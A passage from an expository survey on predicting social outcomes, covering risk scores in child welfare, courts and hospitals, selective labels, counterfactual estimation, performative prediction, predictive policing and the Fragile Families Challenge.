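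Dawid thinks that anyone who has the longer file should normally use it. But detailed forecasts are harder to check, because few past cases resemble each other closely. He therefore accepts that a court might restrict itself to a few simple facts, which a statute could name. He also accepts that a prisoner might appeal because the list left out something important about his case. This is a reasonable defence of a tool like the PSA. A court that relies on it should describe a score as the rate among people with the same nine facts, and let the defendant raise other facts.

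### Do experts know more than the file?

How much a short list loses depends on whether experts have useful information that it lacks. Comparing accuracy can't settle this, because an expert may know something extra and still make worse forecasts overall, like the parole officer who was right about ten men in 50. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a direct test. Let X be the recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's forecast. If the expert adds nothing to the record, then among people with the same X, the forecast has no connection with the outcome:

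$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test looks for evidence against this hypothesis in four steps:

1. Pair up people whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin and, on heads, swap the expert's two forecasts.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the whole procedure many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of these shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random. A very small share suggests that the expert can tell apart people who look the same on file.

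Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut, and whom doctors had to decide whether to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to rate the danger. The researchers treated admission as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

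The doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86 percent of patients, though only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes, and 55 percent of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 percent of patients and would have caught 98 percent of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the two decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

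In the other 956 pairs, a swap made no difference because either the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The test therefore shows that the doctors knew something extra, but not that it mattered for many patients. It also doesn't show that a machine could never use the information. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. A hospital could add this as a tenth feature and rerun the test to see whether the doctors still know more.

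The method also works poorly with long lists of features, because few people then match closely, and it assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the method to college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. In this setting, if advisers aim their help well, their actions will be linked to students' later results, but such a link does not prove that the help was well aimed.

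### What caseworkers do with a score

Few studies have recorded what experts say when they disagree with a file. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For some reports, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years.

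The score used 460 facts from child welfare and benefits records, but nothing from the report that the team was discussing. A new injury was therefore a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, an important fact that everyone in the room knew but the score did not take into account. The caseworkers read the family's history and the new report and formed a view before they looked at the score.

They paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Nobody questioned a score that agreed with the team's view. When a score disagreed, workers usually explained it away, for one of three reasons:

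- **Too much history.** They thought that old records inflated the scores of families with a long file and lowered those of families without one, whatever had just happened.
- **Too much weight on single factors.** They suspected that any mention of alcohol raised the score, whereas they wanted to know whether a parent was driving the child while drunk.
- **Missing context.** The tool could not judge whether a parent in a bitter divorce was a reliable source, or whether the family was already getting help.

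Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions overall. They found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both scores were high (16 and 20).

Some of these complaints were correct, because the tool did not use the new report. Others were guesses. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool had no criminal records. They also never discussed the removal rates shown beside each score, which indicated that even at a score of 20 only 35 percent of children were likely to be removed. Raising objections only when workers disagree with the score is a poor way to find out whether it is wrong, and the transcripts don't show what later happened to the children. Meehl's check would require the county to record each reason for departing from the score and follow up the cases.

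Staff elsewhere have responded more strongly to risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. The workers in Douglas County had little training in how their score worked, and several admitted they had not read the materials, so their reaction may be due as much to how the score was introduced as to the facts it left out.

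### Forecasting courts from their own judgments

Relevant facts must also be on file by the time a forecast would be useful. Research on predicting court decisions often fails this requirement. Researchers can rarely get the claim forms and evidence that the parties filed, so most use published judgments. A judge writes these after deciding the case, and selects and words the facts to support the result. Before a hearing, an employer and a worker may disagree about whether the worker ever complained. Afterwards, the judge may write that the worker "failed to" complain. A model that uses this wording to predict that the employer won is classifying a finished document, whereas a forecast would have to use only what people knew before the decision.

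In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7 percent really predicted court decisions.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much clues to the result matter when models predict the outcomes of claims, using 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Each model saw a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had drawn from the judgment with instructions to leave out the result. The model had to predict a win, a loss or some other outcome. The best model had an average F1 of 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for two legal experts who saw the same text. But human readers found wording that gave away the result in about a quarter of the test claims, and nearly all the standard models did better on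 those claims.

The best model used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had a language model pick out the 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and then varied which phrases the best model could use.

| Phrases available to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 0.561 |
| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test | 0.609 |
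| The 200 removed from both training and test | 0.616 |

The revealing phrases were thus enough to beat the experts, but the model did almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they look for leaks and remove them. The result supports only the weaker claim that these 200 phrases are not the main problem. Everything else in the summaries also comes from documents that judges wrote afterwards, and deleting phrases can't restore facts that a judge left out. The list of phrases is uncertain too. Two legal reviewers agreed on only 73 percent of a sample, and one supposed leak, "unauthorised deduction from", is close to the ordinary name of a type of claim, which the parties would know from the start.

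A cleaner approach is to rebuild the file as it stood on each date. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this for 102,721 American civil cases with 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only earlier documents and comparisons with cases that had ended before the current one began. The researchers trained it on earlier cases and tested it on later ones. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent of all the cases for a rule that always predicts the plaintiff will lose. When it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time.

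Real forecasting from court files is therefore possible, and for some cases very reliable. Adding details about the dispute, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in cases that were already predictable but did little for the others. Once Lera and colleagues controlled for the length of a case, forecasts did not become more certain as its file grew. Perhaps no facts fix the outcome of the hard cases in advance, or perhaps the deciding facts, such as how badly one side needs money, never reach the file. A case can also be predictable even if the law is unclear. Many state court claims are routine suits by companies against people without a lawyer, so the identity of the parties may be enough to predict the result.

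### Can language models read the rest?

Meehl's formulas needed numbers or ticked boxes. Language models can read case notes, interviews and letters, so designers no longer have to record a person's circumstances on a form before a machine can use them. Forms lose information. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares a risk form that more than 30 American states adopted with notes by caseworkers who used it, and finds that the form's scores did not reflect what the caseworkers had written about the families.

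In tests so far, adding real notes has produced modest gains. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records of 471 homeless people from a charity whose workers write a note after every meeting on the street. They predicted which of four levels of housing each person would reach by 2021, from staying on the street to a permanent home. They gave versions of the language model Llama the usual recorded facts, with or without a summary of earlier notes, and compared the predictions with those of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

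| Model | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, no training on the task | 33% | 47% |
| Larger Llama, no training on the task | 23% | 31% |
| Larger Llama, trained on past clients | 70% | 69% |
| Random forest | 61% | not tested |

Notes helped the models that had not been trained on past outcomes, but not the one that had. One structured fact helped more than the notes did. When the researchers pointed the smaller untrained model to the best housing each person had reached before 2019, its accuracy rose from 33 to 62 percent. Notes seemed to make the trained model fairer, since the average gap between a group's hit rate and the overall rate fell from 7.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the test set had only about 70 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women, so one or two cases could account for much of a difference between groups.

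*Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025), which also uses street outreach data, finds that estimates from structured data were about as good as those from a language model. The researchers expected notes to reveal little about later housing. The notes in Lee and colleagues' study were short and heavily redacted, so neither result rules out larger gains from fuller text, or for outcomes that workers write about more directly.

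Longer text would still contain only what somebody noticed and chose to write down. A model can use the professor's broken leg only if someone mentions it, for example in an email. Hardly any two people have identical free-text records, so the model has to treat some differences as important and ignore others when it judges which records are alike. Lera and colleagues make part of this choice visible by comparing each case with its 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar predecessors, which amounts to using three reference classes at once. In most language models the choice is encoded in the weights, and a defendant would find it much harder to dispute than a list of nine facts.

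Language models also bring in information from outside the case file. Watson and colleagues warn that a model's original training data may include a published judgment, or later commentary on it, so the model could reproduce the result of a case instead of predicting it. An institution therefore has to fix a cut-off date for the model's training data as well as for the documents, and the safest test uses cases decided after both dates.

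Posing a social task as a prediction problem also requires specifying in advance what to predict. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for risk tools in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The tools were meant to predict the risk a person would face without any intervention, but the records showed outcomes after whatever the agency, hospital or employer had done. Without guidance, the five newest models handled this mismatch correctly in 23 percent of their answers on child welfare and 2 percent of those on healthcare. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99 or 100 percent. Some answers contained a clear explanation of the problem but code that did not account for it.

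## What if decisions change the outcome being predicted?

Most official records contain the mismatch that the language models in Zhang and Coston's study often missed, because an agency acts on people first and records what happened to them afterwards. Past decisions therefore affect the data used to build a model. Decisions made using the model also affect the outcomes it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more, which makes the default more likely.

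### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

Courts have no record of how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the term selective labels for data in which a human decision determines whose outcomes are observed. The people with recorded outcomes are not a random sample. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge jails the 40 who seem least reliable in the courtroom. Of the 60 released, 6 miss court, while 20 of the 40 in jail would have missed it if released. A model trained on the court's records would predict a 10 percent risk of missing court, but the rate would be 26 percent if the court released everyone. Holdout data would not expose the error, since they also contain only released defendants.

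The New York bail study partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, which works only where cases are assigned to many judges more or less at random. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treats selective labels as a core difficulty in testing AI systems for high-stakes decisions. The paper points to newer statistical methods that researchers have tried in criminal justice.

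In some datasets, everyone has a recorded outcome, but decisions changed some of those outcomes. This is called decision dependency. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses a well-known case based on a study from Pittsburgh. A model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma, because doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed to stay.

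An invented example shows how large the error can be. A child welfare hotline receives calls about two groups of 100 families, and its staff decide which families to investigate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families investigated | 80 | 0 |
| Harm after an investigation | 5% | no data |
| Harm without an investigation | 50% | 20% |
| Harm in the records | 14% | 20% |

In group A, 4 of the 80 investigated families and 10 of the other 20 come to harm, 14 in all. A model that fits these records perfectly rates B as riskier than A, although children in A are in much more danger if the agency leaves them alone. If the agency follows the model and moves its 80 investigations to group B, and they lower harm to 5 percent there too, the number of harmed families falls from 20 to 8 in B but rises from 14 to 50 in A. The total rises from 34 to 58, even though the model is accurate and the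 number of investigations is the same.

### Estimating the risk without intervention

Write T = 1 if the agency investigated a family and T = 0 if it did not. A standard model estimates the average outcome under whatever the agency used to do:

$$E[Y\mid X] = P(T=0\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T=0] + P(T=1\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T=1]$$

For group A this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. The screener needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk if nobody investigates. Since nobody observes Y(0) for investigated families, getting there takes three assumptions:

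1. Ignorability: among families with the same record X, the decision T is unrelated to what would happen without an investigation.
2. Consistency: a family's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the decision it actually received, and does not depend on decisions about other families.
3. Overlap: for every record X that the tool will score, the agency left some families uninvestigated, so P(T = 0 | X) > 0.

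The derivation then takes two steps:

$$E[Y(0)\mid X] = E[Y(0)\mid X,T=0] = E[Y\mid X,T=0]$$

Ignorability gives the first equality, and consistency gives the second. Overlap ensures that the last expression can be estimated from data. In practice, the designer can train the model on the uninvestigated families, and it will predict 50 percent for group A.

Another route keeps every family in the dataset but gives each one a weight. Let $p_0(X)$ be the chance that a family with record X goes uninvestigated, and let w be $1/p_0(X)$ for uninvestigated families and 0 for the rest. The average weight at each X is 1, so under the same assumptions

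$$E[wY\mid X] = E[wY(0)\mid X] = E[Y(0)\mid X]$$

In group A, $p_0$ is 0.2, so each uninvestigated family counts five times. The 10 that came to harm stand for 50 families out of 100.

Ignorability is the hardest of the three to defend, because no data can confirm it. Suppose the screener left alone the 20 families in group A who sounded calmest on the telephone, and X does not include the tone of the call. The other 80 families' risk was then probably above 50 percent, which would make the estimate too low. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova state the general requirement that designers measure every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Evidence that experts use information missing from the file, such as Alur and colleagues' test of emergency doctors, therefore counts against this method.

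The prediction in the bail example fails for the same reason. Here T = 1 means jail, so a model trained on released defendants estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. Its 10 percent estimate is wrong because the judge used courtroom impressions that X leaves out when deciding whom to release.

Consistency fails when helping one person changes what happens to another. A jobseeker who completes a training course may take a vacancy that an untrained neighbour would otherwise have filled, so outcomes without training look worse than they would if the course did not exist. Overlap fails when an institution treats everyone of a certain kind the same way. If a county investigates every report of an injured baby, its records cannot show what happens to such babies without an investigation. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving such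 cases out, since staff already know what to do without a score. This is sensible unless someone wants to use the tool to reconsider whether all such cases should be treated the same way.

### A test on real hotline calls

Coston and colleagues tried this approach on more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on all the calls and a second, counterfactual model only on calls the agency had not investigated. Both predicted whether someone would call about the child again within six months. The researchers did not use removal from home as the target because the agency removes children only after an investigation, so there would be no data on Y(0). Ignorability is more plausible here than in most datasets because the features include the type of allegation and the call worker's ratings of risk and danger.

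Judged against the recorded outcomes, the standard model looked better and the counterfactual one seemed to exaggerate risk. Judged only on uninvestigated calls, the two looked equally good. Neither test shows how well a model estimates Y(0) across all families, so the researchers used a third method, called doubly robust estimation. It estimates average risk without investigation as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[s(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\pi(X_i)}\big(Y_i-s(X_i)\big)\right]$$

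where s(X) is a predicted risk without investigation and π(X) an estimated chance of being investigated. The second term corrects the prediction using its errors on uninvestigated families. Suppose s wrongly gives everyone in group A a 40 percent risk. Among the 20 uninvestigated families it expects 8 to come to harm, but 10 do. Those 2 extra families, each counted five times, add 10 to the 40 that s predicts among 100, which restores the correct figure of 50. With enough data, the estimate is right if either s or π is right. By this test the counterfactual model was better at ranking families and well calibrated, while the standard model underestimated risk.

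The argument is partly circular, because this test also assumes ignorability. But in simulated data, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes for everybody, the usual comparison with recorded outcomes again picked the wrong model. The researchers also compared the models' scores with the agency's later decisions. If caseworkers judge danger reasonably well, the children they eventually placed outside the home should have had the highest scores. Had the agency investigated the riskiest half of calls according to each model, the standard model would have screened out nearly 50 percent of these children, and the counterfactual model 27 percent. As a predictor of placement, the standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while the counterfactual model had a still modest 0.62. Placement also reflects caseworkers' opinions, not only danger.

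Decision dependency can also distort tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a tutor who gets every pupil who attends through an exam, but the girls miss the sessions because they clash with sports practice. Suppose ten boys and ten girls would fail without help. A model that correctly identifies all twenty will seem to have ten false positives among the boys, who passed because of the tutor, and none among the girls. Removing this apparent bias would make the model worse. A similar problem arose in Allegheny County, where the agency investigated more of the calls about Black families. The counterfactual model looked badly calibrated by race against recorded outcomes but well calibrated against estimates of Y(0).

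### Do language models take this step themselves?

Training on the right families takes one line of code, so the main difficulty is noticing that it is necessary. Zhang and Coston wrote requests with seven levels of guidance and sent each one to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times per dataset, collecting 9,240 answers. They counted the code as correct if it trained only on people without the intervention, applied the weights derived above, or included T as a feature and set it to 0 when predicting. One of the older models, Claude Opus 4.8, graded all the answers, including its own. In a sample of 105 answers from the newest models, it agreed with a human grader on 104. The table shows the percentage of correct code in child welfare, healthcare and employment, in that order.

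| What the request contained | Six older models | Five newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Data and task only | 0 / 0 / 20 | 23 / 2 / 78 |
| Also how decisions may affect outcomes | 51 / 57 / 51 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Also a brief mention of the target | 56 / 67 / 79 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
| Also a fuller definition of the target | 68 / 72 / 78 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Formal target and ignorability | 93 / 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
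| Procedure only | 99 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Formal target, ignorability and procedure | 99 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The high unprompted scores in employment probably reflect the data, which come from a job-training study famous in causal inference research. The low scores in the other settings are partly due to how the requests were worded. The least detailed child welfare request was for a model of the re-referral column to inform future screening, so code that predicted this column fulfilled the request as written. However, hurried analysts write requests like that, and the newest models' answers often described the problem in the text but ignored it in the code. This happened in 57 percent of their unguided answers on child welfare, 40 percent on healthcare and 14 percent on employment.

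Many of these answers included an explicit warning in the text that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. The warning appeared in 63 of the 86 child welfare cases and all 21 employment cases, but in only 25 of the 60 healthcare cases. Anyone who runs the code without reading the explanation will miss it.

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newest models in 448 of 450 answers, but it included the hint that screening might protect children, so the person writing it had already spotted the problem. When the request gave only the procedure, they followed it in all 450 answers and named an assumption behind it in only 95. So an analyst could receive correct code without learning that it depends on ignorability.

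### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a model trained on perfect records can change the outcomes it predicts once people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the population of cases Z = (X, Y) that results when an institution uses that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the population it helps to create:

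$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

An analyst who retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same setup can describe a bank, their other example. Half of the borrowers have many debts (X = 1) and half have few (X = −1). The bank forecasts a default risk of ½ + θX and charges higher interest when the forecast is higher, which raises the true risk. In this example, the true risk is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the effect of the forecast.

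| Model | θ | Forecast for indebted borrowers | Share who default | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank starts with the model in the top row and retrains every year, θ moves from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where forecasts match outcomes. The optimal model exaggerates, with a forecast for indebted borrowers that is more than six points too high, but it pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It is optimal only in minimizing the forecaster's error. More of the indebted borrowers default under it than under the other two models, while fewer of the other borrowers do.

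*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that in general stability and optimality do not imply each other. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimum if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and a small change in the model changes the data little enough. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on a model.

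In the child welfare hotline example, after the agency moves its 80 investigations to group B, the next year's records show harm rates of 50 percent in A and 8 percent in B. The agency retrains its model and moves the investigations back to A. The rates then return to 14 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and the next retraining moves the investigations to B again. The cycle never ends, because a slight change in the ranking moves all the help at once. Many institutions use a similar cut-off to separate people who receive attention from people who do not.

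### Can a perfectly matched forecast be useless?

Social scientists worried about such effects long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence outcomes and still match them on average, though they did not show how to find such a forecast.

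*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even if outcomes jump when a forecast crosses a cut-off. The algorithm makes forecasts one at a time, observes each outcome, and adjusts so that its errors average out within any groups chosen beforehand. The final predictor picks at random among the rules used along the way. The result covers forecasts that affect people's outcomes but not their features, so it does not apply if applicants change their files in response.

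Perdomo then shows that such a match can be worth very little. Suppose that a forecast p of some event makes its true probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, the event will happen about half the time, as predicted, and the forecasts will show no meaningful error for any group or pattern in the data. They nevertheless explain none of the variation in outcomes, because every case gets almost the same forecast and has about an even chance of the event. The mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecasting rule could produce here. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would then almost never happen, and always forecasting 1 would do equally well.

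If a forecast of bank failure affected the outcome by frightening or reassuring depositors, forecasts of 0 and 1 would be equally accurate, even though nearly every bank would survive after a forecast of 0 and nearly every bank would fail after a forecast of 1. Measures of accuracy therefore give no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps banks open.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

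The pneumonia model's forecasts would have been self-defeating, because predictions of low risk would have sent asthma patients home, where more of them would have died. Zezulka and Genin contrast this with a self-fulfilling case based on a profiling tool for jobseekers in Austria. Some officials want to reserve the best training courses for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment and not "waste" places on those at high risk. Under that policy, people with high scores would receive less help and stay unemployed, as the tool predicted. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk jobseekers were less likely to get into the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most.

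Ordinary accuracy checks would miss both problems before launch, because the test data come from the old way of making decisions. After launch, the hospital would at least notice that patients it called safe were dying. But the employment service would see its forecasts come true and might conclude that nothing could have helped.

Predictions can also become less accurate because an intervention worked. If a tool predicts a 40 percent risk of dropping out for each of 100 pupils, the school helps them all, and only 10 leave, the tool looks badly calibrated because the help worked. Retraining it on these results would lower the risk scores of similar pupils, who might then not get help next year.

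Zezulka and Genin reject two common responses. The first is to search for forecasts that remain accurate after people act on them, like the stable model or Perdomo's algorithm. They object that this can make a bad outcome permanent. The second is to choose whichever forecast has the best effects, for example by overstating a risk so that a caseworker will act. This might work, but the score then depends on somebody's view of who deserves help, and colleagues with different views can't use it to settle their disagreement. Zezulka and Genin would instead give officials an honest estimate of what would happen under each available decision. In the Swiss data, such estimates suggest that giving the best courses to high-risk jobseekers narrows the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall, so colleagues with different views may disagree less than they think. The proposal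 is convincing where someone can make these estimates well, which again depends on ignorability.

### Feedback in predictive policing

Police forces that use past crime records to plan patrols can distort their data without affecting crime at all. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn. One officer covers areas A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from the urn, patrols the area whose colour it shows, and puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next added ball belongs to A is

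$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

An area therefore gains balls faster if it has more crime, and also if it already has more balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100 percent. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and early luck, and the department never learns that the areas are alike.

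They also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Assigning officers to two areas in proportion to drug use would have put 56.7 percent of them in the area with more drug use, but the simulated department ended up sending all of them there.

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, if the department gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, their formula sends about 54 percent of patrols to B, slightly more than the proportional share of 52 percent. The result in which every patrol goes to one area assumes that the department learns only from crimes its own officers find, which fits drug offences better than burglary. Ensign and colleagues remain concerned because, in their simulations, PredPol, a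 commercial system that several American police forces had adopted, still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B. New entries then arrive in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × $\lambda_A$ and 0.1 × 0.9 × $\lambda_B$, so the patrol shares cancel out and the proportions depend only on the crime rates. Like weighting uninvestigated families, this corrects for how likely a case was to enter the data. A department can use the remedy with commercial software by filtering the input, and in simulations PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around the right ratio.

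The correction assumes that officers and residents detect the same fraction of crime everywhere. If officers stop more people in one area than in another, or residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call, the filtered data remain wrong. The urn model also assumes that crime rates are fixed. If patrols deter crime, they change how much crime occurs as well as the crime that gets recorded, and a department would need to know how much crime each area would have without patrols.

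### What a better estimand repairs

If the hotline's model estimates Y(0), the risk without an investigation, retraining does not reverse the ranking. That risk stays at 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B whichever group the agency investigates this year. Estimating the risk without hospital admission would also have revealed the danger to asthma patients, if doctors had treated enough of them outside hospital to supply the data.

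If an agency follows its scores strictly, it will soon investigate every family like those in group A, and it will get no new records of what happens to such families without an investigation. It can then rely on old records, which become outdated, or leave some decisions to chance. Random decisions may be acceptable for job training, especially when there aren't enough places for everyone, but few people would accept them for children whom the agency believes to be in serious danger.

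A new estimand helps less when people react to the prediction itself. Zezulka and Genin distinguish the effect a score has on the person it describes, through the resulting decision, from the wider effects of a scoring system on a whole population. Borrowers who know how a bank scores them may open new accounts to look more creditworthy, and depositors may withdraw their money from a bank with a poor rating. The outcome "without intervention" then depends on what everyone knows about the scores, so records from before the system existed can't show what that outcome would be.

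Changing the estimand also doesn't make a second hotline call a measure of harm. The families at highest risk without help may not be the ones who gain most from it. Liu and colleagues treat the introduction of any predictive tool as a policy intervention with its own effects. An agency with a perfect estimate of Y(0) would still have to find out whether screeners act on the score and whether the investigations they open keep children safer.

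## How predictable are people's lives?

An agency that has chosen the right quantity to estimate still needs to know how accurately anyone can estimate it. A single project can't settle this, because a poor result may only mean the team chose a bad method. Researchers have therefore run contests in which many teams predict the same outcomes from the same data, and organisers score every entry on cases whose outcomes the teams have not seen.

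### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest to predict life outcomes used data from the Fragile Families study, which follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, visited the families' homes and tested the children's vocabulary. By 2017 the study had collected its age-15 data but had not yet released it to outside researchers, so the organisers could hold a fair contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results.

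The teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15, and they had to predict those outcomes for the other half. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries. The organisers scored them by

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

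where the sums cover the holdout families, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome in the training data, so guessing that average for everybody scores 0. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best score for each outcome.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | Best holdout R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship (such as hunger or unpaid bills) | 0.23 |
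| Child's grade point average (GPA) | 0.19 |
| Child's "grit", or perseverance | 0.06 |
| Family evicted | 0.05 |
| Caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 |
| Caregiver laid off | 0.03 |

GPA ranged from 1 to 4. Guessing the average for every child gave a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 0.65 grade points, and the best model reduced this to about 0.59.

The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, at age 9. The best entries were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many were worse. Similarly, *Predicting Layoff among Fragile Families* reports that a model built from earlier research on why people lose their jobs did not do much worse than the best machine-learning entry.

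The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries hardly helped. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method. Every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades and on families that were evicted.

Researchers had already published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues ask how the forecasts could be so poor when researchers seemed to understand so much. One answer is that most of this research compares groups. A study can accurately estimate the difference in average grades between two groups of children even if grades vary widely within each group.

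### Forty families

To find out why the forecasts failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the winning GPA model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

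They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)] + E[(f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2]$$

The first part, irreducible error, comes from the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second, learning error, comes from the gap between the forecast for those people and their true average. Suppose half of the children with a certain record have a GPA of 2 and half have a GPA of 4, and a model predicts 2.5 for all of them. The squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. Irreducible error makes up 1 of that 1.25, because even the best forecast, 3, would be wrong by one point for every child. The other 0.25 is learning error, which a better model could remove.

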